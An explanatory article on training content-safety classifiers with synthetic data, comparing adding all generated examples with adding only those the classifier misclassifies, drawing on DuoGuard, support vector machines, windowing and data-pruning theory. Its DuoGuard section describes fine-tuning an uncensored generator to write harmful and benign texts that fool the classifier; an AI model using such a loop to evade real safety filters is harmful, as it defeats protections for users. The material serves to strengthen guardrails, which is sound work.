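# Training safety classifiers on misclassified synthetic examples or on all generated data

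## What does it mean to keep only the misclassified examples?

A safety classifier, or guardrail model, labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category such as violence or self-harm. Chatbot operators run one on users' messages, the chatbot's answers, or both, and block or escalate whatever it flags. Many of these classifiers are small language models fine-tuned for the job. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that reads a prompt, an image and a response together and works in 12 languages.

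Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and developers now often have another language model write them. Each of these synthetic examples has an assigned label, safe or unsafe, which may be wrong. A developer can add all of them to the training set (the keep-all rule) or only those on which the current classifier disagrees with the assigned label (the misclassified-only rule). The reasoning behind the misclassified-only rule is that a classifier learns most from its own mistakes.

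### Where the examples come from

Unsafe text is rare in ordinary traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) that, in a sample of user prompts at OpenAI, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At the second rate, a labeller reads about 5,900 prompts on average to find one example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports similar rates for ChatGPT, with signs of suicidal thinking or intent in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. Public chat logs contain more unsafe text, but it is unevenly spread across categories. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the toxic user turns.

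Safe text that looks dangerous is also scarce. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open safety classifier, notes that words about weapons, fraud or malware appear in journalism, legal analysis and victim support as well as in harmful requests. A classifier that has rarely seen the harmless uses learns to flag text for its vocabulary. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, attribute some of the false alarms in existing classifiers to this shortage. Hiring people to fill the gaps is expensive because, as Singh and colleagues note, the labelling requires specialised judgement and exposes annotators to objectionable material.

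A generation prompt describes the text that the developer wants, and that description determines the label. Markov and colleagues filled in a template with random ingredients. One prompt asked for an online forum post about self-harm, narrated by a friend, that included the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, also asked for harmless requests that sound alarming, and gave the model the example of someone asking how to smash a ball in tennis. The generator in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) writes pairs of texts, one risky and one benign, that share their surface wording.

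The prompt often also contains seed data, which are labelled examples that already existed. *Fence* (2026) distinguishes free generation, where the seeds only guide the model, from variations that alter a seed directly. Deng and colleagues show their generator a seed text and ask for a new text from the same domain in a chosen language, with separate instructions for safe and unsafe seeds. The new text gets its seed's label. Whichever method developers use, the label records what they asked for, and the generator may have written something else.

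### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on 50,000 seed examples. She prompts a language model for 10,000 new texts, each with an assigned label, to form the generated pool. She runs the classifier on the pool and compares its predictions with the labels. They agree on 9,200 texts (92%) and disagree on 800. Under keep-all, she adds all 10,000 texts to her training set, and under misclassified-only, she adds just the 800. She then retrains the classifier on the enlarged set, which completes one round, and can start another with the new classifier.

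In symbols, let S(t−1) be the training set at the start of round t, C the classifier trained on it, and G(t) the generated pool, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is a text and y its assigned label. Keep-all is

S(t) = S(t−1) ∪ G(t)

and misclassified-only is

S(t) = S(t−1) ∪ {(x, y) ∈ G(t) : C(x) ≠ y}.

Apart from notation, the second formula is the one by which Deng and colleagues build the training data for DuoGuard, their multilingual safety classifier.

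Both equations have S(t−1) on the right-hand side, so each round adds new examples to the existing training set. "Misclassified-only" describes which synthetic examples are added, though the name can be misread as meaning that the classifier trains only on failures. In the example, the failures make up 1.6% of a training set of 50,800, whereas under keep-all the synthetic texts make up a sixth of 60,000. DuoGuard's seed data alone contains about 2.06 million examples.

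Other developers use the same comparison to discard mismatches instead of keeping them. The pipeline in *JurEE not Judges* (2024) retains synthetic examples when a model's prediction matches the label, and *Shieldstral* (2026) removes examples from public datasets when a language model's verdict contradicts the recorded label. Both treat a mismatch as evidence of a bad label. Keeping only the misclassified examples means treating it as evidence of a weak classifier instead, which will sometimes be wrong.

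### Misclassified, high-loss and uncertain

Researchers often run three properties together when they speak of "hard" examples. To separate them it helps to look at the number behind the label. A classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 for "unsafe" and compares it with a decision threshold. *Shieldstral*, for instance, puts a yes/no question to the model, takes the raw values z for the two possible answers, and computes

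s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

with a threshold of 0.5. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the assigned label. Here are four texts that all carry the label "unsafe":

| Score for "unsafe" | Prediction | Loss | Near 0.5? | Added by misclassified-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | unsafe | 0.03 | no | no |
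| 0.55 | unsafe | 0.60 | yes | no |
| 0.45 | safe | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 0.03 | safe | 3.51 | no | yes |

The two middle texts are almost equally hard, yet the rule drops one and adds the other. It also treats the text at 0.45, a near miss, the same as the one at 0.03, which the classifier gets wrong very confidently. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, a text is misclassified exactly when its loss is above ln 2, or about 0.69. A rule that ranks the pool by loss and takes the top 2,000 would have a different cutoff, and in the 10,000-text example it would include at least 1,200 texts that the classifier already labels correctly.

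Uncertainty differs from both because it can be computed without a label. Lewis and Gale described uncertainty sampling for text classifiers in 1994, in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. On each iteration, they labeled the examples with scores closest to 0.5, half from above and half from below. Padhi and colleagues similarly chose 1,000 examples for human annotators that an early version of their classifier had classified with low confidence, 400 as unsafe and 600 as safe. A text scored 0.03 would never be selected this way. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) covers 13 other measures, including some based on margins and others on how often a model forgets an example during training. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) found that a wrong label also raises loss and lowers confidence, so none of these measures cleanly isolates useful difficulty.

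### Filtering a pool and steering the generator

The developer runs the classifier on a pool of examples that has already been generated and keeps only the ones it misclassifies. This filter can't add or alter examples, but a developer can also change what the generator writes.

Deng and colleagues both steer the generator and filter its output. In each round they fine-tune the generator to favour texts the classifier got wrong over texts it got right, so later pools should hold more failures, and they then filter those pools. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) steers generation using the classifier's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, but does not filter by whether the classifier was right. Each time the classifier stops improving, the method generates more data this way and adds a fixed amount to the training pool. This is close to keep-all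 on a steered pool. When an experiment introduces steering and filtering together, its results cannot show how much of a gain came from each.

### Measuring the classifier that comes out

Evaluators treat "unsafe" as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, equals 2PR/(P + R) and is low unless both are fairly high.

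*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested several older tools on real prompts to a chatbot. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time missed most of the toxic prompts, with a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 11.7% and an F1 score of 20.6%. HateBERT, an open model for abusive language, flagged far too many prompts, with a precision of 6.3%, a recall of 77.3% and an F1 score of 11.6%. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because only 7.10% of the 10,166 prompts in the whole collection were toxic, so a program that called every prompt safe would be right about 93% of the time.

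When unsafe messages are rare, precision is the metric that suffers most. If 500 of a million messages express suicidal thoughts, in line with OpenAI's 0.05%, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 450 of them and about 10,000 other messages, so its precision is roughly 4%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the same classifier would have 99% precision. Small differences in the false-positive rate between two training rules can therefore matter a great deal in use but hardly show on a balanced test.

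Precision, recall, false-positive rate and F1 all depend on the decision threshold, but AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not. To compute it, an evaluator gradually lowers the threshold, plots precision against recall and measures the area under the curve, which reaches 1 when every unsafe text scores above every safe one. Two models can have similar AUPRs but very different F1 scores. On a combined set of harm benchmarks, Padhi and colleagues measured an AUPR of 0.718 for Google's ShieldGemma-27B and 0.746 for their own 2-billion-parameter model, but the F1 scores at the standard threshold were 0.438 and 0.674. ShieldGemma ranked the texts nearly as well, but its recall was 0.295 because it scored most of the unsafe texts below the threshold.

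Adding several hundred misclassified examples can shift all of a classifier's scores up or down, particularly if most of the examples have the same label. F1 then changes even if the classifier has become no better at telling safe from unsafe, so readers of a study that reports only F1 can't tell whether the classifier improved or its scores just shifted.

### Equal generation cost or equal training-set size

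Keep-all and misclassified-only differ in which examples they add and how many. In the example, keep-all adds 10,000 and misclassified-only adds 800. A comparison has to hold one of two budgets fixed.

Both rules start from the same 10,000 texts, but keeping only the misclassified ones discards 9,200 of them. This is the comparison that matters to a developer who has already generated the pool. Generation can take longer than training, and discarding texts afterward recovers none of that time. Deng and colleagues report about 48 hours per round for generating data and 10 for training the classifier.

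When the training sets are the same size, both rules add the same number of examples, so the comparison measures whether a misclassified example improves the classifier more than an average synthetic text does. To add 10,000 misclassified examples when the classifier gets 8% of texts wrong, the developer would have to generate 125,000 texts. Keeping only the misclassified examples can therefore do better in this comparison and still be of little help to a developer who cannot generate that many texts.

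Drawing 800 texts at random from the same 10,000 also equalises the set sizes, without generating more text. On average, the classifier will already label 736 of them correctly and misclassify 64. This random subset is a good control because it differs from the 800 failures only in how the texts were selected. Without it, if training on only the failures works better than training on all 10,000 texts, we can't tell why. Failures may be especially useful, or 10,000 synthetic texts may have been too many beside 50,000 seed examples, in which case any 800 would have worked as well. If the failures instead do worse than the full pool but better than the random 800, then failures are more useful per example, but the discarded texts were useful too.

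The control needs several random draws because a single one can be lucky. Also, if every classifier makes the same number of passes over its data, the keep-all version takes about 18% more update steps than the other two, and the extra steps alone can change the scores.

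## Why would an example the classifier already gets right add little, and when does theory favour keeping it?

How much an example changes a classifier's weights during training depends on how far the classifier's score is from the assigned label. A text that the classifier already scores correctly and confidently causes almost no change, which is the argument for discarding it. This argument is a theorem for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, but it holds only partly for the neural networks that developers now use as safety classifiers. Theoretical work on data selection mostly favours keeping the whole set, except when data are plentiful and the labels are good.

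### The gradient from one example

Let z be the classifier's raw output for a text, also called the logit, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be its score for "unsafe". (Shieldstral's score has this form, with z = z_yes − z_no.) Let y be 1 if the assigned label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". The cross-entropy loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Training follows the gradient of this loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Differentiating L with respect to p gives (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and p itself changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two leaves

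∂L/∂z = p − y.

Each weight's gradient is p − y times the rate at which z changes with that weight, so p − y scales the update that a text causes. The four example texts labelled "unsafe" have scores of 0.97, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.03, so the size of p − y is 0.03, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.97 respectively. The middle two therefore have almost the same effect on training.

In the pool of 10,000 texts, suppose that p − y averages 0.02 in size on the 9,200 texts the classifier gets right and 0.8 on the 800 it gets wrong. On average, one wrong text then contributes as much to the summed gradient as 40 correct ones. In total, the correct texts contribute 9,200 × 0.02 = 184 and the wrong ones 800 × 0.8 = 640. A training pass takes about the same time for every text of a given length, so the correct texts take 92% of the computing time and supply about 22% of the gradient.

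Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to images in *GenDataAgent*, noting that examples with larger gradient updates tend to be more informative. They look for the real photographs for which a classifier gives the correct class the lowest probability, and use an image generator to produce variations on them. They still train on all the real photographs, including the easy ones, along with the generated images. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 87.4% with real photographs alone to 90.1% with the generated images added.

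### What the correct examples still do

The 22% figure is based on the sizes of the gradients, not their directions. p − y is negative for a missed unsafe text, so training raises its score, and positive for a false alarm, so training lowers its score. Suppose 600 of the 800 failures are false alarms and 200 are missed unsafe texts. The bias shifts the logit of every text by the same amount, and its gradient from the failures is 0.8 × (600 − 200) = 320, in the direction of lower scores. Training on the failures therefore also lowers the scores of unsafe texts that the classifier was getting right.

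If those unsafe texts are in the training set, they counteract the shift more strongly the further it goes. An unsafe text with a score of 0.98 has a logit of about 3.9 and a gradient of size 0.02. If training lowers the logit to 0, the score falls to 0.5 and the gradient grows 25-fold to 0.5. The shift stops where many small gradients balance a few large ones. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier with this loss, the balance is exact when the bias is not penalised, so the values of p − y sum to zero over the training set once training has finished. A text with a small gradient needs little correction at the moment, but it can still hold the boundary between safe and unsafe in place later, provided the developer has kept it.

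The problem is worst when a classifier is trained on the failures alone. With two labels, every misclassified text has the label opposite to the old classifier's prediction. A classifier that reversed every old decision would get all 800 failures right and the other 9,200 texts wrong, and nothing in the 800 texts rules this out. The 50,000 seed examples do rule it out, so it matters that misclassified-only adds the failures to this existing training set.

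It also matters whether the developer continues training the old classifier or retrains from scratch. If she continues, the weights already reflect whatever made the classifier right on the 9,200 texts, and the gradients from those texts start at about 0.02 on average. If she retrains with a new output layer, that average no longer applies, because the scores start near 0.5 and so does the size of every gradient. The 9,200 texts then contribute about 4,600 to the summed gradient size in the first pass, and the failures contribute about 400.

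After retraining from scratch, the discarded texts are redundant only if the new classifier learns the same things from the seed data as the old one did. It mostly should, because the old classifier learned from the seed data and got these 9,200 texts right without training on them. This argument is weakest for texts with scores near 0.5. Shuffling the training data differently could have reversed some of those predictions, and training on the 800 new failures may reverse some now.

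### Support vector machines, where the argument is exact

A linear support vector machine computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts a label from the sign. With labels y of +1 and −1, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where C sets how heavily errors count. An example is on the correct side of the boundary when y f(x) is above 0, but its loss reaches zero only when y f(x) is at least 1, which puts it outside a margin on either side of the boundary. Beyond the margin its gradient is exactly zero, whereas p − y only approaches zero.

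Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, describe how they used this property to train object detectors, in work that first appeared in 2008 and 2010. For a car detector, every position and scale in a photograph without a car is a separate negative example, so there are far too many to train on at once. Earlier developers had started with a small sample of negatives and repeatedly added the false positives of the latest model, which is misclassified-only applied to one class. Felzenszwalb and colleagues changed the test and counted an example as hard if y f(x) ≤ 1. Their method repeats three steps:

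1. Train on a working subset of the data.
2. Remove from the subset the examples that are not hard.
3. Add hard examples from the full dataset.

The method stops when the subset contains every hard example. At that point the gradient on the subset equals the gradient on the full dataset and, because the objective is convex, minimizing it on either gives the same solution. It always reaches that point because the minimum of the objective grows as the subset changes, and a finite dataset has only finitely many subsets.

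| y f(x) | Where the example lies | Gradient | Safe to drop? | Added by misclassified-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | correct side, beyond the margin | zero | yes | no |
| between 0 and 1 | correct side, inside the margin | same as for a wrong example | no | no |
| below 0 | wrong side | not zero | no | yes |

Misclassified-only departs from the theorem in the middle row. For example, suppose each text has a single feature x, and the seed data consist of a safe text at 0 and an unsafe one at 10. With C large enough to rule out errors, the machine puts its boundary halfway, at 5. The generated pool contains a safe text at 4 and an unsafe one at 9. The classifier gets both right, so misclassified-only adds neither and the boundary stays at 5. Keep-all adds both, and the boundary moves to 6.5, halfway between 4 and 9. The first classifier would label a new text at 6 unsafe, and the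 second would label it safe. After the move, the two seed texts are beyond the margin, so the developer could delete them without changing the boundary.

A second difference is that Felzenszwalb and colleagues return to the full dataset after every training run, so a dropped example can come back if it is hard for the new model. Misclassified-only examines each pool once, so a text dropped in the first round stays out even if the retrained classifier gets it wrong, unless the developer has stored it and tests it again.

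Even in the exact case, the theorem guarantees only the same classifier as the full dataset would give, with less computation. Deng and colleagues prove something different, that DuoGuard's training loop converges. If training on only the misclassified examples produces a better classifier than training on all of them, the gradient argument alone does not explain why. One possible explanation is that many of the synthetic texts were near copies of one another. The theorem also requires a convex objective with fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes the features as well as the boundary.

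### Older rules that kept only mistakes

Adding only misclassified examples is an old idea in machine learning, used in the condensed nearest neighbour rule that Peter Hart proposed in 1968. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label of the closest one, so a large store makes it slow. As Angiulli (2007) describes it, Hart's procedure starts the store with the first training example, then goes through the others and adds each one that the current store misclassifies. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. The final store classifies every training example correctly, but it is not guaranteed to classify new cases correctly.

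Ross Quinlan used a similar procedure, called windowing, in ID3, a program that learns decision trees. Fürnkranz's *Integrative Windowing* traces it to Quinlan's work on chess endgames in 1979. The program learns a tree from a small random sample, called the window, and tests it on the remaining examples. It then adds the misclassified examples to the window, up to a set maximum, and learns a new tree. It repeats this until the tree makes no more mistakes. Windowing was meant to handle datasets too large for the computers of the time.

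Wirth and Catlett (1988) tested windowing in *Experiments on the Costs and Benefits of Windowing in ID3*. In nearly every experiment, it considerably increased computing time without significant benefit, and they advised against using it on noisy data. Fürnkranz reports that windowing did best in their noise-free tests, such as telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, where it roughly matched plain ID3. On noisy data it did considerably worse, presumably because mislabelled examples enter the window along with the difficult ones.

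Quinlan kept a modified form of windowing in C4.5, the successor to ID3. It made the classes in the window as equal in size as possible, added at least half of the misclassified examples at each step, and could stop before the tree classified everything correctly. On the mushroom data, Quinlan reported time savings of at most 15%.

Windowing can still help when some cases are much rarer than others, as in Fürnkranz's chess example, where seven rules identify the illegal positions with two kings and a rook. The broadest rule covers 30,072 of the 262,144 positions, or 11.5%, and the two narrowest cover 1,456 each, or 0.6%. A small random sample therefore contains plenty of examples for the broad rule but very few for the narrow ones. Once the program has learned the broad rule, it stops adding positions that the rule covers, and the narrow cases make up a growing share of the window. A safety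 developer hopes for the same effect with cases such as requests about self-harm that never use the word "self-harm". The method saves work only if the data are redundant, because if the program needs every example to learn the right rules, all of them end up in the window.

The type of classifier also mattered. On the mushroom data, windowing barely changed C4.5's learning time, but with a program that learned separate rules, the learning time stopped growing at about 3,000 examples. Fürnkranz suggests that this is because a rule learner judges each rule only by the examples it covers, so new examples hardly disturb rules that are already good. In a decision tree, every added example can change the test at the root, and with it everything below. A neural classifier is more like the tree, because all the texts update the same weights.

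### Scarce and abundant data

Hart and Quinlan wanted a smaller training set that would work as well as the full one. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked when a selected subset does better than a random one of the same size. They derived the answer for a simple model, then tested the resulting predictions on image classifiers.

In the model, a "teacher" with weights T labels P random inputs in N dimensions by y = sign(T·x), so every label is right. The inputs are Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate follows a normal distribution. A "probe" classifier with weights J, which has trained on the data only briefly, gives each example a margin

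m = J·(yx).

The selection rule keeps the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins, and a new classifier trains on them from scratch. Its test error depends on f, the number of examples per dimension α = P/N, and the angle θ between the probe and the teacher.

With a perfect probe (θ = 0), the best choice depends on how much data there is (α). When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easiest examples, and keeping the hardest does worse than keeping a random subset. When data are abundant, keeping the hardest does much better than keeping a random subset. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies and hard ones show its exact position. A classifier with little data still needs the rough position, so hard examples are more useful once there is enough data to have found it.

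They also measure how much information each example adds about the boundary. With random subsets, each new example adds less than the one before, so the error falls only in proportion to 1/(fα). A developer who draws on a larger pool and keeps a smaller share of it can hold the gain at about one nat (1.44 bits) per example, and the error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. The share kept, f, has to keep shrinking as the pool grows, because at any fixed f the error eventually returns to the slower rate.

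A perfect probe makes no mistakes, so it correctly classifies all the hard examples in this part of the theory, and keeping only misclassified examples would discard them all. The theory therefore favours selection most in a case where examples near the boundary are valuable and none are misclassified.

Real classifiers make mistakes, which limits how much data a developer can usefully discard. An imperfect probe picks examples near its own boundary, which may be far from the true one. When the angle θ between the two boundaries was 10°, Sorscher and colleagues found no benefit from cutting a large dataset below 24% of its size, and at 20° they found none below 46%. For Gaussian inputs, two linear classifiers at an angle θ disagree on a share θ/180° of cases, so these probes have error rates of 5.6% and 11.1%. Keeping only misclassified examples retains a share equal to the error rate, which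 in both cases is about a quarter of the smallest share worth keeping. The classifier in the 10,000-text example has an error rate of 8%, between those of the two probes.

The comparison is rough, because the misclassified examples are not the same set as those nearest the boundary. It also leaves out the seed data, since the theory covers selection from the whole training set, while the misclassified-only method selects only from the generated pool. In the example, the developer keeps 8% of the pool but 50,800 of all 60,000 texts, about 85%. If the seed data already roughly locates the boundary, she can discard more of the pool than the theory suggests.

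The experiments on images confirmed the main prediction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best strategy for a neural network switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the data grew. The difficulty score, EL2N, is the length of the vector of differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, averaged over several briefly trained networks. With two classes and a single network, it equals √2 × |p − y|, so it ranks examples by the size of the logit gradient.

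The share of data the researchers could discard varied widely. A model already trained on a larger image collection did at least as well after fine-tuning on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. This is the closest of their tests to a safety classifier, which also starts from a pretrained model, although CIFAR-10's labels are much cleaner than those of most generated text. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they needed about 80% of the photographs to match the full set, even with the best scores. Selecting examples by any of the scores also worsened the imbalance between classes, which the researchers had to correct to maintain accuracy.

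*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that scoring each example to select data is generally unsuitable when 30% of the data or less is kept, and so cannot beat the usual scaling of error with data in that range.

### Imperfect labels and imperfect selectors

The model of Sorscher and colleagues assumes that every label is correct, which is a poor match for generated text. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) allows for wrong labels. The inputs are again Gaussian, and three directions describe the problem: w* determines the true labels, w_g the labels the generator assigns, and w_o the scores the selector uses to decide which examples to keep. Generator quality ρ is the cosine of the angle between w_g and w*, and selector quality ρ* is the cosine of the angle between w_o and w*. A value of 1 is perfect for both. The generator's error rate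 is arccos(ρ)/π, so a generator with ρ = 0.951 mislabels 10% of examples.

A rule that keeps hard examples takes those with |x·w_o| below some cutoff, and one that keeps easy examples takes those above it. A linear classifier then trains on the selected examples with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights. As the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, its test error approaches

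E = (1/π) arccos(|m₀|/√ν₀),

where m₀ measures how far the learned weights point in the true direction and √ν₀ is their length on the same scale. Both depend on the selection rule, on the angles between the three directions and on the ratio of dimensions to examples.

The formula becomes much simpler if the selector is perfect, the penalty is negligible and examples far outnumber dimensions. Let G be a standard normal variable that stands for the selector's score, and let q(G) be 1 if the rule keeps the example and 0 otherwise. Then

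E = (1/π) arctan(γb/(fc)),

with f = E[q(G)], the share kept, γ = E[q(G)G²], b = 2E[q(G)φ(τG)], c = 2E[q(G)Φ(τG)G] and τ = ρ/√(1 − ρ²). Inside these definitions E[·] stands for an average, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

If the generator mislabels 10% of examples, this formula gives an error of 10% for a classifier trained on all of them, because the classifier learns the generator's boundary. Training on the hardest half gives an error of about 8.5%, and training on the easiest half gives about 0.7%. The easiest half has such a low error because all the wrong labels in this model lie between the generator's boundary and the true one, and few of them are far from the true boundary. A language model can also mislabel texts far from the boundary, so easy examples probably help less in practice.

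The paper's second theorem generalises the pattern. It favours hard examples when generator and selector are both close to perfect, and easy ones when the selector is close to perfect but the generator is not. It only ranks rules that keep the same share of the data, so it does not show whether a subset beats the full set. For that, Dohmatob and colleagues compared different shares under four conditions, with theoretical curves and simulations that agreed:

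| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Little data** | full set best | full set best |
| **Abundant data** | full set best | small set of hard examples best |

In this model, keeping all the examples is the better default, and training on a subset of hard examples works better only if the labels are good and the data is abundant. A developer cannot easily tell which case applies to her, because abundance here refers to the number of examples per dimension, which has no obvious counterpart in a fine-tuned language model.

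The paper also analyses a label-aware rule, which keeps an example only if the selector agrees with its assigned label and the example passes the difficulty test. Misclassified-only selection instead keeps only examples where the selector disagrees with the assigned label. If the selector were perfect, all of those labels would be wrong. The paper's evidence for selecting hard examples therefore applies to hard examples whose labels the selector accepts.

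Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNet, using one model both to label photographs and to select among them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 photographs, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million, and nearly matched training on the true labels. The larger training set both improved the labels and made data more plentiful, so the experiment does not separate the two conditions. The team also retrained a model on its own labels over several rounds. Accuracy fell when it trained on all the examples but held steady when it trained only on hard ones with valid labels.

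They use the same theory to explain seemingly conflicting results in training language models for mathematics. On AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for one fine-tuned on the full pool of 59,000. But on the hardest AIME questions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute this to the base model being already strong on most of the questions and weak on the hardest. These results come from several research groups with different training data, so they are consistent with the theory but don't test it. If the explanation is right, it complicates the case for selection in safety work, since a classifier may be strong on ordinary harmful requests and weak on a new language or a new kind of harm. The same developer might then do best with a small, difficult set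 for ordinary requests and all the data she can generate for the new language or harm.

### Hard examples change during training

The three researchers also co-wrote *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, whose method steers an image generator towards examples on which the classifier is uncertain. Its theory assumes that labels are correct and that selection keeps examples close to the selector's boundary. It predicts that selecting harder examples raises accuracy for a given amount of data up to a point, after which stricter selection lowers it. Its error formula is Φ(−μ/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's margin on test examples. This formula approximates the margin as normally distributed, which the later arccosine formula does not need to do.

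In the experiments, the classifiers trained only on generated images. One group used a fixed set generated in advance, and the other started with an ordinary set that the method then enlarged. On ImageNet-100, classifiers trained on the growing set needed 400,000 images to match the best result from the fixed set, which took 3 million. On the full ImageNet, they did better with 640,000 images than the other group did with 13 million. Within each dataset, all the classifiers trained for the same number of steps, so extra training does not explain the gap. Because the growing set kept all its earlier images, the results support adding difficult examples to an ordinary set but do not show whether a developer should drop every example the classifier already gets right.

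A further test used filtering instead of steering. It started with a classifier trained on 130,000 ordinary images, then added the 130,000 images the classifier was least certain about from pools of up to 2.4 million. The number added was always the same, so only the strictness of the selection changed with the size of the pool. Accuracy rose at first as the pool grew and then fell, probably because the strictest selection picked up harmful outliers. Steering the generator took 1.82 times as long per image, but it needed about a fifth as much compute time overall as generating a large pool and discarding most of it.

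They also tracked the images that the classifier misclassified when those images were added to the training set. Its error on them had been lower earlier in training, before it had seen any of them. The classifier had become worse at some of them as it learned other things, so it can later misclassify an example that it once got right. The same can happen with the 9,200 texts that the developer discards. If she stores them, she can run each new classifier over them and recover the ones it now gets wrong, which costs far less than generating new texts.

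## What happened when safety classifiers were trained on their own failures?

Only one experiment seems to have compared training a safety classifier on all the generated data with training it on only the failures, and the failures worked much better. *DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper now titled *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, reports average F1 scores after one round of 63.3 with seed data alone, 64.1 with all the generated data and 70.8 with the filtered failures. Other experiments changed what the generator wrote instead of which texts the developers kept. In those, ordinary text did about as well as text aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, though in one case it needed more rounds to catch up.

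### How DuoGuard's loop works

DuoGuard is a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier for English, French, Spanish and German. Deng and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5, a small open language model, by replacing the last layer with 12 outputs, one for each category of harm. Their generator is an uncensored 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is willing to write harmful text in several languages. Each round has five steps:

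1. For each seed text, the generator writes eight new texts in a chosen language, and each takes the seed's label.
2. The researchers discard texts that differ from the seed by more than 200 characters and texts in which the generator apologises or refuses. They also have the original generator, before any fine-tuning, rate each text for harm.
3. The current classifier labels the remaining texts, and the ones it gets wrong join the training set.
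4. The researchers retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged set.
5. They fine-tune the generator to write more texts like the failures.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of texts, making it more likely to write one and less likely to write the other. The preferred text in each pair must fool the classifier and have a harm rating that fits its label (1 or 2 for safe, 3 to 5 for unsafe). Without the second condition, the generator could succeed by writing harmless text when the prompt asked for something harmful. The classifier would correctly label the text safe, but the loop would count this as a classifier error.

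Fine-tuning the generator adds about 16 hours to each round.

### Failures against the whole pool

If adding only the failures raises the classifier's score by 7.5 points, and adding the whole pool, which includes them, raises it by 0.8, then including the rest of the pool reduces the gain by 6.7 points. Redundancy can't explain a loss of that size, because redundant texts would waste training time but leave the score roughly unchanged. Either some of the other texts harmed training or there were too many of them.

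The extra examples in the keep-all set may have hurt the classifier because they had not been through the other filters. The failures had passed checks on length, refusals and harm ratings, as well as the test of whether the classifier was wrong. If the keep-all set had not passed those checks, it would have contained texts such as apologies labelled "unsafe" because they came from unsafe seeds. The experiment would then have compared filtered failures with unfiltered data, and a filtered keep-all set might have scored much higher than 64.1.

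The size of the pool is another possible cause. If the researchers ran the loop over all 2.06 million seeds, eight texts per seed would come to about 16.5 million in a single language, or 89% of the enlarged training set. The classifier would then have learned what safe and unsafe text looks like mostly from the generator's output. Training on a random subset of the generated texts, as large as the set of failures, would have tested this explanation.

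Because the comparison reports only F1, part of the 6.7-point gap could also be a shift in the classifier's scores.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a cleaner design, but it fine-tunes a chatbot's language model to respond safely, so it cannot settle what works for a classifier. The experiment samples 64 of the model's responses to each adversarial prompt, and three safety classifiers vote on whether each response is harmful. A prompt is eligible if the model gave some harmful responses and some harmless ones. The hard and random training sets both come from these eligible prompts, and each prompt has the same target response in both, so the sets differ only in which prompts they contain.

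The main text of the 2026 version of the DuoGuard paper does not include the comparison. The comparison is still the best direct evidence for training only on misclassified examples, and the gap is large, but it is stronger evidence for the whole filtering procedure than for any single filter.

### Gains by language and model size

DuoGuard's scores improved in French, Spanish and German after the first round, with the largest gains in Spanish and German. By the second round, those two had caught up with French, and all three were closer to English. The final averages over six benchmarks were 74.9 in English and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other languages.

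English makes up 81.4% of the seed data, and most of the synthetic texts added in the first round were in the other three languages. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more text in those languages, whether or not the classifier had misclassified it. Another experiment, which used no synthetic data, shows how large that effect can be. The researchers trained one classifier on the English seeds and another on the English and French seeds, which had not been chosen for difficulty, then tested both on translations of OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Adding French raised F1 from 51.3 to 65.2 on the French version. F1 also rose by 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German, although the added text included neither language.

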